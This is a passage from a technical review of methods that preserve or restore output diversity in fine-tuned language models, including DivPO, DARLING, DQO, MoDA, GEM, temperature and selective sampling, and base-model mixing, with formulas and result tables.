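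This clearly improved the trade-off between quality and diversity, but on a task where variety need not lower quality, because one invented name is as good as another. The selection criterion also overlaps with the diversity measure, since choosing people with rare names directly raises the share of unique names. Selecting by log-probability instead still gave 46.3% unique names, with a slightly lower quality score.

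In the second test, models had to give five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's answers contained 74.6% more unique words than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on quality. That result alone could reflect a trade of quality for diversity. But Lanchantin and colleagues also varied DPO's β and the untuned model's temperature, and DivPO was at least as diverse as these baselines at every level of quality. Comparing diversity at equal quality can show that a method improves the trade-off.

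The advantage mostly disappeared when the untuned Llama model turned the keywords into paragraph-long stories.

| Source of keywords | Unique words in the stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 709 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 784 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

DivPO used practically the same number of unique words as DPO at the same level of quality. Linear interpolation between DivPO's results at ρ = 10% and ρ = 20% gives about 771 unique words at the untuned model's level of quality, compared with 766 for the untuned model itself. For full stories, ρ therefore mainly sets the balance between quality and diversity.

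### Multiplying quality by difference in meaning

Diversity-aware reinforcement learning (DARLING), from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changes the reward in GRPO. A trained classifier compares the $n$ responses to a prompt in pairs, setting $d(y_i, y_j)$ to 0 if two responses mean the same and 1 if they don't. The new reward is

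$$r_{\mathrm{DARLING}}(y_i) = r(y_i) \times \mathrm{Norm}\left(\frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)\right)$$

where Norm keeps the diversity term between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model writes four jokes. Two use the same pun and score 9 each, and the other two are distinct and score 7 each. The repeated jokes each differ from two of the other three, so their reward becomes 9 × 2/3 = 6, while the distinct jokes keep their 7. Ordinary GRPO would have made the pun more common, but DARLING makes it less common. If the pun had scored 12, its reward would be 8, which is still higher than 7. The formula assumes positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small diversity value would raise it.

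Both methods further trained instruction-tuned Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts. Quality is the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Diversity is the number of responses with different meanings on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that allow many answers.

| Model | Quality, 8B (%) | Diversity, 8B | Quality, 70B (%) | Diversity, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9 | 5.28 | 44.6 | 2.95 |
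| GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 | 73.3 | 2.31 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 4.34 | – | – |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 | 80.4 | 4.26 |

DARLING beat GRPO on both quality and diversity at both model sizes, and stayed ahead when Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2. This is among the best evidence that ordinary preference tuning falls short of the best achievable trade-off between quality and diversity.

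Some of DARLING's improvement in quality came from dropping the step in GRPO that divides rewards by their standard deviation. That step exaggerates tiny differences when a noisy reward model gives all the responses similar scores. Dropping it from ordinary GRPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%, over half of DARLING's gain, but raised diversity only from 2.08 to 2.28. DARLING is still better on both measures than GRPO without that step. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING scored 31.1% against 33.9% for ordinary GRPO, a difference close to the margin of error.

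DARLING's diversity classifier was trained on the same human annotations as the one NoveltyBench uses to count distinct responses, so training rewarded nearly the same thing that the benchmark measures. Replacing the classifier with a reward for unusual four-word sequences gave similar win rates but a NoveltyBench score of only 3.59.

The mathematics results avoid this problem because the test counts correct answers. On competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 26.9% accuracy with one attempt when trained with DARLING, compared with 23.4% when trained with GRPO. With 128 attempts, the averages were 61.0% and 53.4%. The reward for unusual word sequences lowered single-attempt accuracy to 22.5%. Models often earned it by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

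### Rewarding the spread of a group

Average distance between outputs has a weakness as a training target, because a model can score well by producing two groups of near-copies that lie far apart. DQO (diversity quality optimisation), the method proposed in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, uses a determinant to avoid this. For $k$ responses to one prompt, the objective is the average of

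$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x, y_i) + \alpha \log \det L(y_{1:k})$$

minus the usual KL penalty, where $L$ contains the dot products of the responses' embeddings. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the embedding vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, it is $1 - c^2$, which is 0 for copies and 1 for unrelated responses. If any two responses in a larger group are identical, the whole determinant is 0, however distant the others are.

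A group with near-copies would then have a bonus close to minus infinity, which makes training unstable. The practical version adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix and gives each response a bonus based on how much it increases the determinant. In a group of four, a response identical to the other three gets a bonus of 0.22, and one unrelated to them gets 0.69, before weighting by α.

When asked to recommend a city to visit, a model trained with GRPO kept naming the same one. Using the determinant as the diversity reward produced the most varied recommendations. With average distance as the reward, two cities dominated, which shows that the theoretical weakness of average distance occurs in practice.

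On general instructions, the scores compare with PPO as follows. The quality columns come from a reward model.

| Method | Distinct 4-grams | Quality of one response | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| DQO, α = 1 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.73 |
| DQO, α = 2 | 0.82 | 5.42 | 8.69 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 |

At α = 1, DQO improved on PPO in every column. At α = 2, it gave up some single-response quality for much more variety, but the best of ten responses was still better than PPO's. DQO also beat the baseline at different temperatures and training lengths. The diversity measures count shared words and phrases or use a language model as the judge. None of them is the embedding determinant that DQO rewards, which makes the diversity result more convincing than DARLING's NoveltyBench score.

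The method still depends on a good reward model. When the reward for mathematics problems was based only on the final answer, the model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which made its responses look more diverse.

### One model with several roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) takes its title from a test in which a model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 responses, compared with 18 for the untuned model. Its method, mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA), puts a line such as "You are role 3" before the user's prompt. The roles have no descriptions. During training, six roles answer the same prompt, and each response $y_i$ receives

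$$r_i = \lambda_q\, r_{\mathrm{qual}}(y_i) + \lambda_d\, g(y_i) \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)}{2} + \text{penalties}$$

The distance to the nearest other response discourages any two roles from giving the same answer. The gate $g$ is 1 if the response is good enough and 0 otherwise, so poor responses receive no reward for being different. The penalties apply to excessive length, changes of language and formatting faults.

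The gate's threshold is calculated from the scores of five responses by the original model. It is the lowest score plus a fraction of the distance from the average to the highest. If the lowest score is 2, the average is 5, the highest is 7 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 3. The gate therefore excludes very bad responses but can admit some that are worse than the original model's average.

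Users who want a single answer can leave out the role, and the model then responds in its standard mode. The main comparison measures quality in that mode and diversity with the roles included. For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, while embedding diversity on open-ended questions rose from 0.13 to 0.48. These figures show that the model kept its abilities, but they do not measure the quality of the varied answers.

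Quality and diversity were measured on the same kind of output in three other tasks: responding to open-ended prompts (NoveltyBench), proposing hypotheses to explain a dataset (HypoBench) and generating ideas for future papers (PreScience). Each table cell gives quality, then embedding diversity.

| Model | NoveltyBench | HypoBench | PreScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 4.58, 0.22 | 4.03, 0.14 | 4.25, 0.16 |
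| DARLING | 4.00, 0.34 | 3.73, 0.21 | 4.03, 0.19 |
| DivPO | 4.87, 0.38 | 3.89, 0.20 | 3.96, 0.23 |
| MoDA | 5.47, 0.47 | 3.80, 0.55 | 3.96, 0.18 |

MoDA improved the frontier between quality and diversity only on NoveltyBench. On HypoBench it gained much more diversity but lost a little quality, and on PreScience DivPO was more diverse than MoDA at the same quality. When the model reasoned before answering, MoDA traded quality for diversity on NoveltyBench too, as diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.80 and quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. DivPO beat DARLING on both NoveltyBench scores in this comparison, but DARLING's own paper ranked DARLING higher, so neither ranking is secure.

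MoDA's most impressive diversity score is based on embedding distance, which its training reward also uses. When measured with a separately trained classifier of whether two responses differ, diversity on the open-ended questions rose much less, from 0.40 to 0.47. Some of the variety also comes from giving the model six different prompts, which would not be possible under the per-input measure in Kirk's experiment. Training did add variety, since MoDA's embedding diversity was 77% higher than the untuned model's with the same role prompts.

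### Keeping entropy during SFT

Most of these methods begin with an instruction-tuned model, which may already have lost much of its variety in SFT. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, try to prevent this during SFT itself. When the training text says "I like coffee", the ordinary SFT loss raises the probability of "coffee" and lowers that of every other token, including "tea", until "coffee" has all the probability.

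Their method, GEM, weakens this push on the less likely alternatives. For each token it minimises

$$\sum_{y} q(y)\big[\log f(y) - \log f(y_{\mathrm{real}})\big], \qquad q(y) \propto f(y)^{1/\beta}$$

where $f$ is the model's distribution, $y_{\mathrm{real}}$ is the token in the training text, and training treats $q$ as fixed at each step. This β is separate from the KL coefficient. Setting it to 1 gives ordinary SFT. At 0.7, the value in the main experiments, $q$ is sharper than $f$. If "coffee" has reached 90% and "tea" has the remaining 10%, ordinary SFT pushes "tea" down with a strength of 0.10 and GEM with a strength of about 0.04.

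After training on the responses in UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B gave more varied answers with GEM than with ordinary SFT, with an entropy of 0.76 against 0.42. Single answers were about equally good. GEM had a chat win rate of 24.9% against 24.5% for SFT, and a success rate on short programs of 32.6% against 32.7%. The added variety helped when the model made many attempts. With 100 attempts at each program, GEM solved 82.5% of the problems and SFT 75.5%. The best of 32 chat answers also had a win rate 3.1 points higher with GEM than with SFT.

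It would also be useful to compare GEM with SFT sampled at a higher temperature. If the data showed every possible continuation in its true proportions, GEM's exact solution would raise the data's token probabilities to the power 0.7 and rescale them. Sampling from a perfectly trained SFT model at a temperature of 1.43 would give the same distribution. Any practical advantage of GEM over raising the temperature would therefore have to come from avoiding overconfidence when each prompt has only one or a few example answers.

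Later researchers focused on variation in meaning rather than in tokens. The DQO paper criticises GEM and similar methods for preserving variation between tokens when people usually care about differences in meaning, and DARLING's experiments with word sequences support that concern. GEM is still relevant to the finding that SFT can cause most of the loss of diversity, but its tests stop at SFT, so they don't show whether the extra variety would survive preference tuning.

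### Tests on summaries

Of these methods, DQO has the most direct evidence on summarisation. Researchers used it to train a model on CNN/DailyMail and compared the model with one trained with PPO, sampling ten summaries per article at temperature 1. In the paper's plots, single summaries from the DQO model received similar or higher rewards than those from the PPO model, the best of several received higher rewards, and all six diversity measures were higher. This suggests that PPO was below the quality-diversity frontier for news summaries as well. But the quality scores come from a reward model, which can miss invented details.

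The main experiments for DivPO, DARLING, MoDA and GEM cover tasks other than TL;DR summarisation, as do the comparisons of divergences. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes adding a reward for novelty to PPO. On TL;DR, it reports more diverse outputs than ordinary PPO, with comparable alignment to human preferences. As in DQO's test, summaries that add false claims could count as more diverse.

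DARLING would also need changes to suit summarisation. If its classifier judged all the summaries of a post to have the same meaning, every diversity value would be zero, and so would every reward. The model would then learn nothing from that post, even if some summaries were much better than others.

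## Whether diversity can be recovered when sampling

Retraining a model is expensive, and most people who use a finished model can only change how they sample from it. That may be enough to recover the lost diversity if the tuned model can still write alternative outputs well but almost never does. If it can no longer write them well, the variety has to come from more training or from another model.

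### What raising the temperature does

Suppose a tuned model has two good summaries of a post and writes the first 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time. If the software treated each summary as a single choice, a temperature of 1.5 would raise the second summary's probability to 4.5%, and a temperature of 2 would raise it to 9.1%. The chance of seeing the second summary at least once in sixteen attempts would rise from 15% to 52% at a temperature of 1.5 and to 78% at a temperature of 2.

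In practice, software applies the temperature to each token, and most of the alternative tokens are bad. Suppose the right token has a 99.9% probability at every step, and 1,000 wrong tokens share the remaining 0.1%.

| Temperature | Second summary, as a single choice | Wrong token at each step | 40-token summaries with no wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 2% |
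| 2 | 9.1% | 50% | almost none |

Each wrong token is still unlikely to be sampled at a temperature of 1.5, but there are so many of them that the output usually contains at least one. Top-k and top-p sampling remove much of this tail of unlikely tokens, along with any unusual but good tokens in it.

A temperature for complete texts, like the one in soft preference learning, avoids these errors. But Skobelev and colleagues prove that it keeps the model's ranking of its outputs, even when that ranking is wrong. Suppose people split 30–70 between two answers and the model splits 95–5. Some temperature will bring the model to 70–30, which is as diverse as the human split, but the model will still favour the answer that most people reject.

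Matching the amount of variety doesn't guarantee the right kind of variety in practice either. According to *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), OLMo needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training data. At that setting, more of its text fell outside the range of the real continuations, and its text scored as less plausible under an independent model.

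### Precision and recall

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, explain why high temperatures often fail to recover diversity. They compare a model's outputs with a reference set of texts. Precision is the share of outputs that resemble the reference texts, and recall is the share of reference texts that resemble something the model writes. Nonsense can raise entropy without raising recall, because it doesn't resemble the reference texts.

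They prove an upper limit on both quantities that tightens as the temperature rises. At a very high temperature the model picks tokens almost at random, so its precision can't exceed the tiny fraction of all token sequences that make acceptable text. They estimate that 0.03% of the vocabulary covers 90% of the next token's probability in competitive programming, compared with 3.9% in stories.

In a simplified case, recall first rises with temperature, as neglected tokens become more common, and then falls as errors dominate. Models trained on multiplication problems followed this pattern. On programs and stories, recall rose little or not at all before it fell. For programs, Verine and colleagues defined recall as the extra share of problems solved with 100 attempts instead of one. This definition should favour high temperatures, because recall then rises when first attempts get worse and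 the 100-attempt total stays the same.

Lowering the temperature, on the other hand, usually raised precision. Verine and colleagues therefore suggest training a model for high recall and then sampling it at a lower temperature. One of their losses reweights ordinary SFT:

$$-\sum_{l} \bar{q}_l^{\,1-\alpha} \log q_l$$

Here $q_l$ is the probability the model gives to the $l$-th token of the training text, and the bar means that training treats the weight as fixed. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary SFT. At α = 1.4, a token with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 6.3 and one with a probability of 90% gets 1.04, so the model learns mostly from tokens to which it gives low probability.

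Another of their losses skips tokens that the model already predicts well enough. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, it raised recall on stories from 8.9% to 12.6% and left precision at 81%. With two larger Llama models, recall rose much more (from 8.1% to 19.0% and from 4.4% to 26.9%), but precision fell by 18 and 26 points. On several tasks, the new losses still gave higher recall than ordinary SFT at the same precision once the temperature was adjusted. The new losses are all alternatives to the SFT loss, so the results don't show how much of the added recall would remain after preference tuning.

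### Temperature after preference tuning

Raising the temperature seems to restore little diversity in preference-tuned models too, although the evidence is limited. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that top-p had no visible effect on the diversity of stories, and that temperature had a notable effect only on the SFT version of OLMo. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of a DPO model's survey answers and hardly affected the spread of its answers. That study didn't test temperatures above 1, which people would normally use to get more variety.

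*SparsePO* (2024) compared DPO with several of its variants on TL;DR summarisation. The methods differed less in relevance and variety of wording as the sampling temperature rose, and at 1.0 all the models scored about the same. A ranking of tuning methods at one temperature may therefore not hold at another.

### Changing the temperature by position

A high temperature does no harm at some tokens but can lead to a wrong answer at others. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopping problem in which the model has written "So the cleats cost". The most likely next token, "20", leads to the correct total of 115, while "30" leads to 105.

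They define the risk of sampling after a prefix $x$ as

$$\mathrm{risk}(x) = R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[R([x, v])\big]$$

where $R$ is 1 if the model reaches the right answer by always choosing its most likely token from that point on, and 0 if it doesn't. The second term samples one token $v$ first. If the model would write "20" 60% of the time and "30" 40% of the time, the risk is 0.4.

Calculating this risk during generation would be far too slow, so Troshin and colleagues train a small classifier to predict it from the model's internal activations. About 500 training problems were enough. Selective sampling takes the most likely token where the classifier predicts a high risk and samples at a high temperature everywhere else.

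They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 25 answers per problem, and plotted accuracy against the diversity of the correct answers at different temperatures. The area under this curve was 0.42 on GSM8K (0.38 for the best standard method), 0.47 on a variant of GSM8K (0.40), and 0.30 on problems from a competition dataset (0.25). The method was ahead along the curve, mainly at higher temperatures, so it did more than trade accuracy for variety.

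Diversity here mostly means different word sequences, so some of the gain may be in phrasing. Summaries have no answer key, so they would also need a different $R$, such as a check for false claims. The risky tokens would then probably be names, dates and numbers.

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) has the model first write a short statement of the intended content at a high temperature, then the full text at a lower one. When the task was to write comments on news stories, this gave more coherent text at a given level of diversity. Instruction-tuned models still had much less variety in meaning than base models.

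### Mixing in the model from before tuning

Another way to recover variety is to keep the reference model from before tuning and use it during generation. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo et al., 2024) derives a rule for this from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. Raising the ratio of tuned to reference probabilities to a power λ turns the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ into $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, which is what training with a penalty of β/λ would produce. Setting λ = 0.5 has the same effect as doubling β, and setting λ = 0 gives the reference model.

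The result is exact for complete texts, and the method approximates it one token at a time. On TL;DR, the mixtures won about as many comparisons as models retrained at the corresponding β. Liu, Guo and colleagues didn't measure diversity, but applying their method to Kirk's RLHF model would give a range of mixtures between it and the SFT model without further training, and would show how much quality is lost at each step towards SFT-level diversity. The sweep of β failed to show this.

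*Mind the Gap* proposes a more cautious mixture, called conformative decoding. It shortlists the tokens that cover 95% of the tuned model's probability, then averages the two models' log-probabilities within that list. Diversity among stories written from the same prompt rose significantly but modestly in four of five models, and precision did not drop. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no such gain.

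### Base-aligned collaboration

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, switch between the two models instead of averaging them. They first sampled ten answers to each of a set of open-ended requests. Llama-3-8B, the base model, gave 8.13 different answers on average and the tuned version gave 2.58, so the base model was 3.15 times as diverse. A reward model scored the quality of the base model's answers at 1.28 and the tuned model's at 7.62. Reward scores have no natural zero, so the paper's description of the tuned model's quality as 5.95 times as high is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the preferences the same but shrink the ratio to 1.6.

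Their best rule for choosing a model works as follows:

1. If the tuned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the tuned model writes it.
2. Otherwise, if the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold γ, the base model writes the next token.
3. In all other cases, the tuned model writes.

The base and tuned models can switch only between words. After "This summer, visit", the base model might give no destination a probability above 0.08. This is below γ = 0.2, so the base model would choose the destination. After "the Grand", it would give "Canyon" a probability close to 1, so the tuned model would continue. With a higher γ, the base model generates more of the text.

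Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the method on instructions, dialogue and creative writing, using 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. They varied each method's setting to draw a curve of quality against diversity. Coverage is the area under this curve, and the other columns give the share of the best points found by any method.

| Method | Coverage | Best points, varied wording | Best points, varied meaning |
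|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, varying temperature | 0.098 | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| Tuned model, varying temperature | 0.186 | 49.0% | 29.2% |
| Nudging (tuned model adds tokens to base text) | 0.261 | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| Base-aligned collaboration | 0.403 | 24.9% | 40.5% |

Collaboration had the widest coverage and the largest number of best points for variety in meaning. The tuned model had more of them for variety in wording, which the paper attributes to long, poor-quality texts generated at high temperatures.

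Mixing in the base model may matter more than the rule for when to switch to it. On one dataset, switching at random between the base and tuned models had a coverage of 0.451, compared with 0.474 for the best rule, though that rule supplied nearly twice as many of the best points for diversity of meaning. A control that switched between two tuned models had a coverage of only 0.014.

In a test with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Wang, Yang and colleagues held quality fixed by choosing γ so that the average reward matched that of min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less likely than the top one. With this γ, 15% of pairs of answers to the same question had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p. The answers were therefore more diverse than min-p's at equal quality, as measured by the reward model, but most pairs were still similar.

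Human raters also found the collaborating models more diverse than the tuned model in 79% of comparisons on one dataset and 64% on another, and rated their quality higher on both. The tuned model's average reward in this test was 5.93, well below the 7.62 in the first comparison. It may therefore have run at a raised temperature, and the raters might have preferred its writing at ordinary settings.

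At high values of γ, some outputs stopped too early. None of the main tests used summaries, where a base model could easily introduce a false claim when it picks a name or a number.

### Putting base-model layers back

In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) copy some of the base model's layers into the tuned one to avoid running two models. They choose the layers with a quick test in which the model must name a random digit or letter from a given range. The test picked six of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B and sixteen of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

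Across poems, stories and jokes from three models, embedding diversity rose by 42.5% on average and quality fell by 2.1%. Averaging the two models' weights throughout the network raised diversity less (27.3%) and lowered quality more (6.0%). The advantage persisted when every model ran at a temperature of 1.5. On questions with many valid answers, restoring the same number of layers at the start of the network had little effect, and restoring them at the end sometimes reduced accuracy.

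### What each method needs

| Method | Second model | Access | Extra work | Quality in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | None | Sampling settings | None | Usually falls |
| Selective sampling | None | Token probabilities and activations | A trained classifier | Compared across temperatures |
| Conformative decoding | Base model | Both models' token probabilities | Runs two models | Precision held |
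| Base-aligned collaboration | Base model | Base model's token probabilities | Runs two models | Matched in one test |
| Layer restoration | Base model | Both models' weights | Up to an hour to choose layers | Fell by 2.1% |

Unlike best-of-16, none of these methods needs extra samples to produce one output. People who use a commercial chatbot usually can't access its base model or activations, but they can change the prompt, as in verbalized sampling, and sometimes the temperature.

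### Suppressed or erased

If a change in sampling alone restores good alternatives, tuning must have suppressed them without erasing them. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence of this in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They forced models to begin with unlikely continuations, let them finish each text with their most likely tokens, and had a judge decide whether the result was valid. Many good continuations ranked far down by probability, mixed in with bad ones.

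The models then sampled the first two tokens of each output only from tokens that this procedure had marked as valid. Embedding diversity reached 0.40. The best results from ordinary methods, with at least 80% of outputs valid, were 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. The filter takes too much computation for normal use, but it shows that the models could write different valid texts when their opening tokens were restricted to valid ones.

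In a simpler test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state. When the software was given only the number of valid tokens at each step, and kept that many of the top-ranked tokens, the model could name the states equally often without mistakes. It had ranked every valid token above every invalid one but given most of the valid tokens too little probability.

Raising the temperature also introduces errors, so its failure to recover diversity doesn't show that tuning has erased it. For the same reason, the failure of other simple interventions, such as suppressing the written reasoning of Olmo 3's Think models, is weak evidence that the diversity is gone.

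Success is just as ambiguous for methods that use a base model. In base-aligned collaboration and layer restoration, the variety may come from the base model's words or weights, so both methods could work even if the tuned model had lost the alternatives completely. Conformative decoding is a partial exception because it can choose only tokens on the tuned model's own shortlist. The tuned model therefore still had the options promoted at each step, although the method relies on the base model to determine which ones to promote.

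Researchers could test directly whether the RLHF model can still write varied summaries by giving it the first five words of SFT summaries that differ from its usual one and letting it finish each. If it wrote good summaries that kept to the new angle, that would show it can still produce the alternatives after tuning. If it returned to its usual summary or wrote a worse one, restoring the alternatives would probably take more training or help from the SFT model.
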